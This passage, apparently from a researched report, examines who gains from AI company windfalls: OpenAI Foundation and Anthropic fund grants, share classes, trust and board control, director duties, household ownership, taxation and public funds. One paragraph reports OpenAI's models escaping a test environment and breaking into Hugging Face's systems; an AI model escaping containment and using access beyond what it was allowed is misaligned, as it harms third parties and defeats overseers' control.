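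### From shares to grants

The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and assets of $167 billion at the end, more than any other US charity, including Harvard University. During the year it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.025 per cent of its year-end assets. That comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation had held its new shares for only two months.

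Its grants have since grown. The Foundation approved $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It has promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", meaning protection against risks from AI, but Taylor gave no deadline when announcing this. At the pace of those eight months, $1.5 billion a year, approving the whole amount would take almost 17 years.

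US tax law requires private foundations, which are typically funded by a single family or company, to spend roughly 5 per cent of their investments each year. On $167 billion, that would be over $8 billion, about 200 times what the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025. But the New York Times describes the Foundation as "not private", so the rule apparently does not apply to it. It does not apply to Anthropic's fund either, because the fund isn't a charity.

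A foundation can still grow under a payout rule. Suppose it holds $100 billion of shares whose price rises by 16.6 per cent a year, the rate that triggers OpenAI's warrant, and it sells 5 per cent of its shares each year to pay for grants. After 15 years it has given away $197 billion and still owns shares worth $463 billion. If it gives nothing, it ends with $1 trillion. The grants reduce its final wealth by more than half, but they help people throughout those 15 years. If the shares instead lose most of their value, the money it gave away early will have done more good than the shares it kept.

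It makes sense for a foundation to hold its shares if their value grows faster than the cost of doing the same good later. A foundation set up to support displaced workers may reasonably wait until many workers have been displaced. But an early grant for a vaccine or a safety measure may prevent harm that no later sum could undo. The OpenAI Foundation hasn't published a rule for deciding when to hold its shares and when to fund grants early.

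### Selling the shares

Grants are usually in cash, but the Foundation owns almost nothing except stock in a private company. It could borrow against its shares or give some of them directly to other charities, but to spend tens of billions it will probably have to sell. Investors paid $11 billion for OpenAI shares in November, so the Foundation could presumably find buyers for a similar amount, but it could not sell $270 billion of stock at the same price.

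To raise the whole $25 billion at the November valuation, the Foundation would have to sell about 2 per cent of OpenAI, which would leave it with around 20 per cent. It appoints OpenAI's directors through separate rights, so it could sell without giving up control. Selling should become easier if OpenAI goes public in 2027, as Deutscher reports it plans to.

Anthropic's shares already trade publicly, but its fund would face a similar problem because its stake is so large. The fund's $70 billion of stock is not much less than the roughly $81 billion that Anthropic sold in its public offering, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Selling the stock over several years would disturb the price less, but the price could fall in the meantime.

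### One company's shares

A financial adviser would tell most charities not to keep all their money in one company. Tax law also generally bars a private foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock. The Lilly Endowment became one of the largest US foundations by holding on to shares of the drug maker Eli Lilly, but its success is weak evidence for concentration because foundations that kept shares in failed companies are no longer on lists of the largest.

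The possible effect of AI on jobs gives the Foundation a better reason to keep its wealth concentrated in OpenAI. If AI replaces a great deal of human work, the need for charity may be greatest when AI companies' shares are worth most. The Foundation's stake would then act as insurance, and selling it early to buy government bonds would weaken that protection. But this works only if the profits go to OpenAI. If a rival wins the market, or competition leaves most of the value with customers and suppliers, workers could lose their jobs while the Foundation's shares fall. A charity with shares in many AI companies, chip makers and data-centre owners would be better protected against that.

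Concentration also creates a conflict of interest. The Foundation plans to fund work on the risks of AI, and some of that work may show that OpenAI should delay a product or spend more on safety, which could lower the value of the Foundation's own assets. OpenAI sees the Foundation's stake in the company as an advantage, because the Foundation has more to spend as the company grows. That is true for health research, which poses no such conflict. For research critical of OpenAI, the Foundation would answer the conflict more convincingly by funding institutions that can publish whatever they find.

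### Who chooses the recipients

The OpenAI Foundation's board decides on its grants, and Anthropic's board currently decides for Anthropic's fund, both without having to ask the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that three days after announcing the fund, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee it or who would receive the money. Anthropic promised to publish the fund's structure and governance in the coming months.

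These boards may choose well. Without waiting for a legislature to agree, a foundation can support an unfashionable field of research for twenty years, or help people in countries whose governments have no power to tax an American AI company. Anthropic defends its fund by comparing it with the large share awards that technology companies often give executives, and the public clearly benefits more from the fund than from those awards.

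A foundation stake compares less favourably with a tax or a public stake. Fourteen per cent of a $15 trillion company is $2.1 trillion, and a handful of directors would decide which diseases, countries or groups of workers to spend it on. A person who lost their job to AI could apply for help but would have no right to any of the money.

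## Nonprofit and trust control: who decides whether gains are paid out

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, many of the people who oversee the charitable money also control the company's own profit, which is a much larger sum. Suppose Anthropic made $100 billion in a year after tax. If its directors paid it all out as a dividend, about $14.6 billion would go to Amazon and $13.4 billion to Google, based on the stakes Zinner gives for the end of the flotation. The seven co-founders would receive roughly $10 billion. If the directors spent the money on computing instead, suppliers would be paid first and shareholders might profit later. The directors could also spend it on safety research or donate it, or they could have charged customers less in the first place. A person or trust that owns no part of the profit can influence all of these decisions by choosing the directors.

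Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic stated in its filing that it had not developed "commercially attractive" image and video models because it wanted the computing power for research and safety. The cost to shareholders is unclear, since the computing power may have earned more in other uses.

### What directors owe, and who can sue them

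Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit stated in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest deserves. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors meet their duty to shareholders if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board would probably meet this standard whether it used $50 billion to cut prices or paid it to shareholders.

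Members of the public cannot sue for a better balance, because directors owe them no duty under these provisions. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company can sue or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation, 2 per cent was worth $25 billion. At Anthropic, about 24,000 shares at the offer price would meet the $2 million threshold. Anthropic's flotation therefore gave many more investors the right to sue, and most of them will presumably want more money for shareholders. A charity could also buy $2 million of shares and argue for the public, but it would face the same lenient test of the directors' judgement.

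The directors must report to shareholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit. They do not have to publish the report unless the company's charter or bylaws require it.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation, allows directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone except shareholders. Anthropic didn't think this was enough, so it created a trust to choose some of the directors.

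### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's charter separates votes from money almost completely:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
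| F | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The public bought Class A shares in November. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures suggesting that such arrangements have not usually hurt investors. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. But most of those companies were presumably trying to maximize profit, while Anthropic has told investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial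 interests, even in the long term.

Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. The seven chip and computing companies that bought shares alongside the flotation also received Class N shares. Supply contracts still give some of these companies a say over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent.

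The single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. One place was empty at the time of the flotation. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They appoint their own successors and only have to notify a committee of Anthropic's board first. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee.

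*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could not order a price cut or a donation, but they could replace directors who refused to approve one. Their majority on the board is narrow. One of their four seats was vacant in early October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

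The Class F share gives the founders far more votes than their own shares would. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or less than 1.5 per cent of the company. They decide by majority how to use the Class F votes, and if they can't agree, the votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. Selling new shares cannot dilute the Class F share's 50.1 per cent of the vote, and a founder can give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say. Anthropic's founders, who have promised to donate 80 per cent, can therefore do so without losing control, unlike founders at most companies.

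A founder can lose their place by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The Class F share lapses once there have been fewer than three members for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need several years to replace the whole board.

Class E gives employees votes on a few protected matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as tie-breaking. They may matter most in a dispute between the founders and the Trust.

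### Dividends, and how to overrule the Trust

Anthropic's policy is to pay no dividends, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. A later board could change the policy, normally with four of seven votes. Shareholders cannot normally force a dividend by vote, so the Trust's right to choose four directors may matter more for payouts than the founders' 50.1 per cent. The board also decides whether to add shares to Anthropic's public benefit fund as the share price rises, and the trustees could choose directors who favour doing so.

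But shareholders can change the Trust. Under its original design, they could agree on an amendment with the trustees, or a supermajority of shareholders could impose one without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. The power to act without the trustees' consent was meant as a failsafe in case trustees misused their position.

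Critics worried that letting a supermajority of shareholders override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could make the Trust useless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that outsiders could not judge the Trust's strength without knowing how large the supermajority was. In early October 2026, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the stock market filing later that month, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

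If so, the people best placed to overrule the trustees also own a lot of stock. Suppose the trustees chose directors who wanted to give customers most of a windfall through lower prices. Founders and employees would lose money, and if enough of them objected, they could overrule the trustees. The founders' pledges make this less likely, but a founder who plans to give away 80 per cent of a fortune may still want it to be large.

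### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has both a large stake and control. It appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, points out that only the Foundation can appoint directors but that it is not the only one with a right to remove them. Others may therefore be able to dismiss a director, but the Foundation chooses the replacement. (These rights come with OpenAI's own Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's.)

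The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing OpenAI's restructuring. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

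This rule affects the distribution of gains only indirectly. If the committee delays a model that would have earned $5 billion, shareholders lose that money, but the public doesn't receive it. Customers may buy from a rival instead, and the public gets, at best, protection from a dangerous product. Decisions on dividends and prices normally fall under the ordinary balancing duty, though OpenAI has not explained publicly where it thinks "safety and security" ends, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

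The attorneys general still have a role. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs and publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, the first of which was due in autumn 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" (Ebrahim, 2026). Anthropic was never a charity, so it did not have to negotiate terms like these with an attorney general.

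The arrangement's main weakness is that the two boards are nearly the same. When the restructuring closed, every director of the Foundation also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI had a year to give the Foundation a second director who was not on the company's board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain complained that this had not happened. OpenAI had meanwhile added two people to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are OpenAI customers.

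Later that month the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he had joined the safety committee but was only a non-voting observer on the company's board. If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. These nine are responsible for overseeing their own decisions as company directors, though they must attend annual training on their duties to each organisation.

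### Does control bring the public any money?

The OpenAI Foundation funds its grants from its shares, which it could own without appointing any directors. Its control over who sits on the board would add money for the public only if the directors paid out more than an ordinary board would, or paid different people.

A dividend is an expensive way for OpenAI to fund charitable work. The Foundation owns about 22 per cent of the company, so for it to receive $10 billion, OpenAI would have to pay out about $45 billion, of which $35 billion would go to Microsoft, employees and other investors. If OpenAI gave $10 billion directly to a charity instead, the other shareholders would bear $7.8 billion of the cost. Delaware law probably allows such a large gift. An ordinary board would hesitate to make it because shareholders could vote the directors out, but OpenAI's directors keep their seats as long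 as the Foundation wants them. OpenAI has not announced a gift of that size.

The Foundation's record doesn't suggest that control reliably leads to such decisions. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about safety. The board had the legal right to fire him, but OpenAI needed its staff and its investors' money, and both groups had a share in its future profits.

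The restructuring of October 2025 is more direct evidence, because it concerned money. The nonprofit controlled the company and had a claim to nearly everything above the profit caps. Its board took advice from independent financial advisers, then voted unanimously to exchange that claim for stock that would probably be worth far less if the company became extremely successful. Control did not prevent the nonprofit from giving up much of a possible windfall. It made the exchange easier, because the same people were on both sides of the bargain.

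Critics doubt that the Foundation is willing or able to use its remaining powers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company, though it has hired staff for its grants. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Outsiders do not know whether the safety committee had heard about earlier warning signs. The episode concerned safety, where the Foundation has the most authority, so it is reasonable to doubt that part-time directors would be more forceful about prices or dividends. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

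Yet the critics' own evidence shows that the nonprofit has some real control. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for information had held up others, and that nobody had resisted. Those delays probably cost OpenAI some revenue, which an ordinary investor-controlled board might not have accepted. Aprill also considers the final settlement stronger than earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit handing out grants with little say over the business. The attorneys general seem to have done much to improve it. If OpenAI's directors proposed another exchange that shrank the Foundation's stake, the attorneys general could investigate and go to court. An Anthropic customer or displaced worker who disliked a decision by Anthropic's board would have no official with a similar mandate to turn to.

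Nonprofit or trust control might also become more useful as a company grows richer. In 2023 OpenAI needed to keep its staff and investors. A company that earned $500 billion a year would need little new capital, and if AI did much of its work, a walkout might do less damage. Its directors could then insist on lower prices or enormous donations more easily than the 2023 board could insist on a new chief executive. But they would also face more pressure to pay shareholders, because there would be more money to pay out. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called Anthropic's reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

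OpenAI's directors may face that pressure soon, since the company reportedly plans to go public in 2027. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that, after going public, the Foundation will still be able to appoint and remove directors and the safety committee will keep its powers.

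## The people and states behind the shareholders, and the taxes they pay

If OpenAI or Anthropic pays out a windfall, much of the money will go first to other companies. Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns more than a fifth of OpenAI. These companies have shareholders of their own, from billionaires to people with a few hundred dollars in a retirement account, and governments tax the money at several points on its way to them.

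### Amazon's stake, traced to households

Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion at the IPO price of $83 a share, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon had invested about $18 billion in total. It also kept convertible notes that would give it another $128 billion of shares at that price, but a limit on its stake prevents it from converting all of them for now.

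Data on American shareholders in general give a rough idea of who is behind that stake. Peck and Phillips (2026) report in *AI wealth effect* that the richest 1 per cent of US households held 51 per cent of stocks and mutual funds in the second quarter of 2026, while the poorer half held less than 1 per cent. They use data from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose figures for late 2025 can also be used to estimate the share held by the groups in between.

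If foreigners own a fifth of Amazon and American pension funds own another fifth, American households own the other 60 per cent, some of it through mutual funds and index funds. That would give them $97 billion of Anthropic. The table divides this sum among about 135 million households, assuming they own Amazon in the same proportions as other shares.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Part of stocks and funds | Part of the $97 billion | Average per household |
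|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 24% | $23 billion | $172,000 |
| Rest of the top 1% | 27% | $26 billion | $21,000 |
| Next 9% | 38% | $37 billion | $3,000 |
| Next 40% | 10% | $10 billion | $180 |
| Poorer half | 1% | $1 billion | $14 |

If Anthropic's share price rose tenfold, every sum in the table would too. A household in the poorer half would then have $140 on average, and one in the top 0.1 per cent would have $1.7 million.

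The true split could be more equal than this, because the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* count shares in private companies, including family firms, along with listed ones, and the very rich probably own most of the private shares. It could also be less equal, because Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, still owns a large block of the company's shares.

Pensions spread the gains more widely. According to Federal Reserve figures, in early 2026 the richest 1 per cent held about 12 per cent of the money in retirement accounts whose value rises and falls with the market, but only about 7 per cent of traditional pensions, which promise a fixed income. But a retired teacher with a fixed pension receives the same income even if the pension fund's Amazon shares rise. The employer gains instead, because it can pay less into the fund. A teacher's employer is usually a state or city,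 so the benefit goes to taxpayers.

### Founders, venture funds and foreign states

Founders own their shares directly. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had about $29 billion of stock in early December 2026, before deducting the gifts they have promised. Elon Musk became the world's first trillionaire when SpaceX, which makes rockets and AI, went public in June, according to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). The wealth of the top 0.1 per cent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 per cent has grown by 68 per cent, according to Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026), though AI is only one of the causes.

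Nolan lists the venture capital firms Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, General Catalyst and Sequoia among Anthropic's backers. Universities, charities and pension funds typically supply most of the money in venture funds, and the partners who run a fund usually keep about a fifth of its profits. If a fund turned $100 million into $10.8 billion, its partners would take about $2.1 billion and its investors would get the other $8.7 billion. A university that had supplied 5 per cent of the money would receive about $430 million, which it could spend on scholarships or research.

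Nolan also names state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi as investors in Anthropic, but does not give the size of their stakes. In one known purchase, an Abu Dhabi company paid $500 million for Anthropic shares in the FTX bankruptcy. If it had kept them all, they would have been worth roughly $14 billion at the flotation price.

A state fund can make a large difference to a small country. Qatar has perhaps 350,000 citizens, so a gain of $10 billion would be worth nearly $29,000 per citizen, compared with about $29 per person in the United States. But citizens don't necessarily receive the money. In Qatar and Abu Dhabi, the rulers decide how to use it, much as a company's directors decide whether to pay a dividend.

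### What the flotation changed

Almost all the money raised in Anthropic's flotation went to the company. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the 1,127 million shares, for about $2 billion of the $93.5 billion total, according to Anthropic (2026). The flotation mainly gave existing owners a market where they could sell later. It also let ordinary savers buy shares, but at a much higher price than earlier investors had paid.

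In the next table, prices from before the flotation are adjusted for a ten-for-one share split, which is inferred by comparing earlier and later figures. The prices for Amazon's notes come from Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The last column uses the 3 December closing price of $121.04, from MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

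| Buyer | Price per share | Value of $1,000 invested |
|---|---|---|
| C round, May 2023 | $1.12 | $108,000 |
| Amazon's early notes | $2.09 or $5.05 | $58,000 or $24,000 |
| H round, May 2026 | $58.90 | $2,060 |
| Flotation, November 2026 | $83 | $1,460 |
| Stock market, 3 December 2026 | $121.04 | $1,000 |

The early investors took a much bigger risk, and many of their other investments presumably failed. But someone who buys at $121 cannot expect a similar gain. For their money to grow 108-fold, Anthropic would have to be worth about $170 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

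Many people will soon own Anthropic shares without choosing to. Index funds buy the companies on a published list, and Anthropic will join one such list, the Nasdaq-100, on 21 December. The list's operator used to make new companies wait for months but now admits the largest after 15 trading days. Funds with over $800 billion follow the index, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites estimates that they will buy about $6 billion of Anthropic stock. A saver with $10,000 in such a fund would have about $75 in Anthropic.

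These funds have to buy at whatever price the market sets. Anthropic's shares closed below $83 as late as 25 November, but by 3 December they had risen almost 50 per cent from their lowest close. An index fund may therefore pay far more than a bank's clients paid a month earlier.

The S&P 500, which many pension plans follow, is slower to admit new companies. A company must have traded for at least 12 months and been profitable over the past year. The index's operator considered relaxing its rules for very large companies but decided to keep them (Veiga, 2026, *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs*). The wait protects savers from buying at the height of early excitement, but they miss any gain in the meantime. They do already own a little of Anthropic through Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

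### How governments tax the gains

People who own no shares still have a claim on AI companies' profits, because governments tax those profits. The US federal government takes 21 per cent of a company's taxable profit, and most states take a few per cent more. Shareholders also pay tax when they receive dividends or sell at a gain. The top federal rate on both is 23.8 per cent for shares held for over a year.

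Amazon's stake in Anthropic shows how these taxes add up. Suppose Amazon's share of Anthropic's profit is $100 before tax, and both companies pay out everything they can. Anthropic pays $21 in federal tax and sends Amazon $79. Amazon pays tax on only half of that dividend, which costs it $8.30. If a rich American receives the remaining $70.70, they pay $16.83 in tax and keep $53.88. A university or pension fund would pay little or nothing at this last step. Foreign governments are mostly exempt too. Other foreign investors usually pay US tax on dividends but not on gains from selling shares.

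If Anthropic keeps its profit and buys chips, the government gets only the corporate tax, $21 on each $100 of profit. The retained profit should raise the share price, but shareholders owe nothing on that gain until they sell. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, gained $62.9 billion on paper between January and September 2026. At 21 per cent, the tax on that gain would be about $13 billion, but Amazon can defer it for as long as it keeps the shares.

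Employees face higher rates because shares received as pay are taxed as wages, at a top federal rate of 37 per cent. An engineer who receives $1 million of shares may owe up to $370,000. But the company can deduct the $1 million from its taxable profit, which saves it $210,000 once it has enough profit. The government's net gain is then up to $160,000, not counting payroll taxes. If the shares later rise in value, the engineer owes only the lower rate on the increase. Founders usually acquire their shares for almost nothing when the company starts, so they owe the lower rate on nearly the full value of their shares, and only when they sell them.

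Some owners never pay tax on their gains. A founder who sold $29 billion of shares would owe up to $6.9 billion in tax. If the founder keeps the shares until death, the law treats the heirs as having bought them at that day's price, so they can sell at once and owe nothing on the earlier gain. In the meantime, the founder can live on money borrowed against the shares. A separate tax of 40 per cent applies to large estates, but rich families often reduce it with trusts and gifts made years earlier.

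Gifts to charity have a similar effect. If a founder gives away $12 billion of shares, nobody pays tax on the gain, whereas a sale would have incurred up to $2.9 billion in tax. The founder can also deduct the gift from other income, within limits. Taxpayers therefore bear part of the cost of the pledges at Anthropic, though the government loses the tax on the gain only if the founder would otherwise have sold the shares.

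Companies can reduce their own taxes too. They deduct wages, research and most equipment, and can use losses from earlier years to offset up to 80 per cent of a year's taxable profit. An AI company that spends everything it earns on new data centres may pay very little tax for years while its shareholders' wealth grows.

An AI company can also assign the rights to its models to a subsidiary in a country with lower taxes and record part of its profit there. The United States taxes such foreign profit at a reduced rate, and many countries have adopted a 15 per cent minimum for large companies, though American groups have won exemptions from parts of it. Only governments with the power to tax the profit receive revenue from it, so a country may lose thousands of call-centre jobs to an American model and collect no tax on the resulting profit.

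### A tax as a silent stake

In 1948 the economist E. Cary Brown showed that a tax can give the government the same payoffs as owning part of every investment. This holds only if companies can deduct the full cost of an investment at once and the government refunds the tax value of any loss.

Suppose the tax rate is t, and an investment costs I and later brings in R. With the deduction, the investment costs the company (1 − t)I, and after tax it brings in (1 − t)R. The government contributes tI and receives tR, like a partner who puts up a fraction t of the money, takes the same fraction of the proceeds and has no vote.

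The next table applies this to a $100 billion data centre at a 21 per cent tax rate. The government contributes $21 billion through the deduction, and the company pays the other $79 billion.

| Money the data centre brings in | Company receives | Government receives |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $15.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| $200 billion | $158 billion | $42 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.37 trillion | $630 billion |

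In each row, the company gets the same return per dollar as it would without the tax. In the second row, it doubles its $79 billion instead of doubling $100 billion. The tax therefore gives it no reason to turn down a good investment.

If the data centre earns only an ordinary return, so does the government's $21 billion, and the government could have earned that return elsewhere. It is better off only when investments earn more than usual. This kind of tax therefore falls on windfalls without anyone having to define them in advance.

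By this reasoning, the US government may already have a larger claim on Anthropic than the company's public benefit fund. If Anthropic became worth $15 trillion to its shareholders, entirely from profits taxed at 21 per cent, those profits would be worth about $19 trillion before tax. The government's part would be worth $4 trillion, compared with about $2.1 trillion for the fund after five increases.

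Real taxes differ from Brown's, most importantly in how they treat losses. The US government doesn't refund part of a company's losses. The company can only deduct them from later profits, so if it fails, the deduction is worth nothing. Suppose a start-up spends $100 billion on a project that has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $1 trillion and otherwise brings in nothing. Its average gain before tax is $100 billion. At the official rate of 21 per cent, it pays $189 billion in tax if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The average tax is $37.8 billion, almost 38 per cent of the average gain.

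With a 12 per cent chance of success, the average gain before tax is $20 billion and the average tax is $22.7 billion. The start-up would do better not to try, although the project is worthwhile for society. Google could attempt the same project and deduct the loss from its other profits if it failed, so in effect it would get the refund. The tax rules therefore favour established companies over start-ups in risky research.

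Borrowing causes a departure in the other direction. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 5 per cent for a project that also earns 5 per cent. Deducting the full cost immediately saves it $21 billion in tax at a 21 per cent rate. A year later it receives $105 billion, deducts $5 billion of interest, and owes tax on the remaining $100 billion, which is again $21 billion. The government has in effect lent the company $21 billion for a year without interest, to support a project that made no profit. US law limits deductions for interest, partly to prevent this.

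A tax claim is also less secure than a shareholding. A company cannot simply cancel an investor's shares, but Congress can change the tax rate by passing a law. In 2017 it cut the rate from 35 per cent to 21. In Brown's terms, the government gave up 14 per cent of every American company's future proceeds, and the shareholders paid nothing for it. Congress could also raise the rate again without anyone renegotiating a contract.

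### Taxing an economy with less human work

Governments depend heavily on taxes on wages, so AI could reduce their revenue at a time when many people are losing their jobs. Suppose wages make up $60 of every $100 of income, and taxes take 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of income from capital. The government collects $24. If wages fall to $30 and capital income rises to $70, it collects only $19.50. To get back to $24, it would have to raise the tax on capital income to about 21 per cent.

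But AI may make the economy grow. If total income doubled to $200 and wages stayed at $60, the same tax rates would bring in $39. So a fall in labour's share of income doesn't necessarily reduce revenue. Whether governments run short will depend on how fast the economy grows and how much of the new profit they can tax.

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider how taxes should change if machines can do almost all economically valuable work. In the first stage they describe, AI replaces workers, but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments can rely more on taxing consumption. In the second, AI systems that run themselves may use a growing share of resources for their own expansion, and a tax on human consumption would miss that share.

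A consumption tax shares some advantages with Brown's tax. It doesn't tax money while the owner invests it, and it taxes a windfall when somebody spends it. But very rich people spend only a small part of what they own. A founder with $29 billion who spends $100 million a year would pay $20 million under a 20 per cent tax, less than a thousandth of the fortune, and would keep whatever political influence comes with the rest. Poorer people spend most of their income, so they would pay a larger share of it in tax than rich people would, unless the government compensated them.

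The same economists warn against taxing AI indiscriminately. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, distinguish final services, which people consume, from productive investment. A tax on a family's AI tutor works like any other sales tax. If a laboratory uses AI to develop a drug, the tax raises the cost of development, and the laboratory may do less research. A flat tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, would apply equally to both uses. The two can be hard to separate, for instance when a self-employed lawyer uses one subscription for work and for planning holidays.

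In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood argue for taxing rents much more heavily than ordinary returns on investment. A rent here is income from something nobody can produce more of, such as land, radio spectrum or a unique set of data, so a high tax cannot reduce the supply. A summary describes taxing rents more heavily as the paper's central principle of efficiency.

The rent in an AI company's profit is much harder to measure, because investors needed the prospect of some of that profit to take the risk. Brown's tax avoids this problem even at a rate of 90 per cent, but the government would then pay 90 per cent of the cost of every failure. Managers would also have little reason to save money, since a $100 million private jet would cost the company only $10 million after tax. A company would save $900 million in tax for every $1 billion of profit it moved beyond the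 tax authority's reach, compared with $210 million today.

For the later stage, Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing self-running AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Suppose such systems control resources worth $100 billion, which grow by 20 per cent a year. The government could take all the growth, $20 billion a year, for ever. If it waited ten years, the resources would grow to $619 billion, and it could then take $124 billion a year.

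Whether people should start the tax now or wait ten years depends on how much they care about the future. If they discount later money at 10 per cent a year, waiting is worth $477 billion today and starting now is worth $200 billion. At 30 per cent, waiting is worth only $30 billion and starting now is worth $67 billion. This assumes that people can still collect the tax after ten years without it, from AI systems that have become six times richer. If there is much doubt about that, even patient people have good reason to start early.

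In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) compares the possible effect of AI on taxation to the changes that brought in the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax, and notes that some of those responses came late, after the economy had already changed.

Delay also affects who pays. If Congress doubled the corporate tax to 42 per cent, a company that now keeps $79 of every $100 of profit would keep $58. A share valued at $121 on the basis of those after-tax profits would drop to about $89 as soon as investors expected the change. Whoever owned the shares that day would bear the loss, including savers whose index funds had just bought them, while investors who had paid $1.12 and already sold would lose nothing.

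## Public funds in practice: Norway and Alaska

A government that taxes a windfall can spend the money at once or save it in a fund and spend the returns. To judge a public fund, it helps to know where its money comes from, what the fund invests in, and who may spend how much each year. Norway and Alaska both built their funds from oil revenue. Norway uses the returns in its national budget, while Alaska splits them between its budget and equal cash payments to residents.

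| | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Taxes on oil profits and the state's own oil holdings | At least a quarter of mineral royalties |
| Latest value | $2.3 trillion | $91.9 billion |
| Value per resident | About $410,000 | About $124,000 |
| Guide to yearly spending | 3% of the fund | 5% of its average value over five earlier years |
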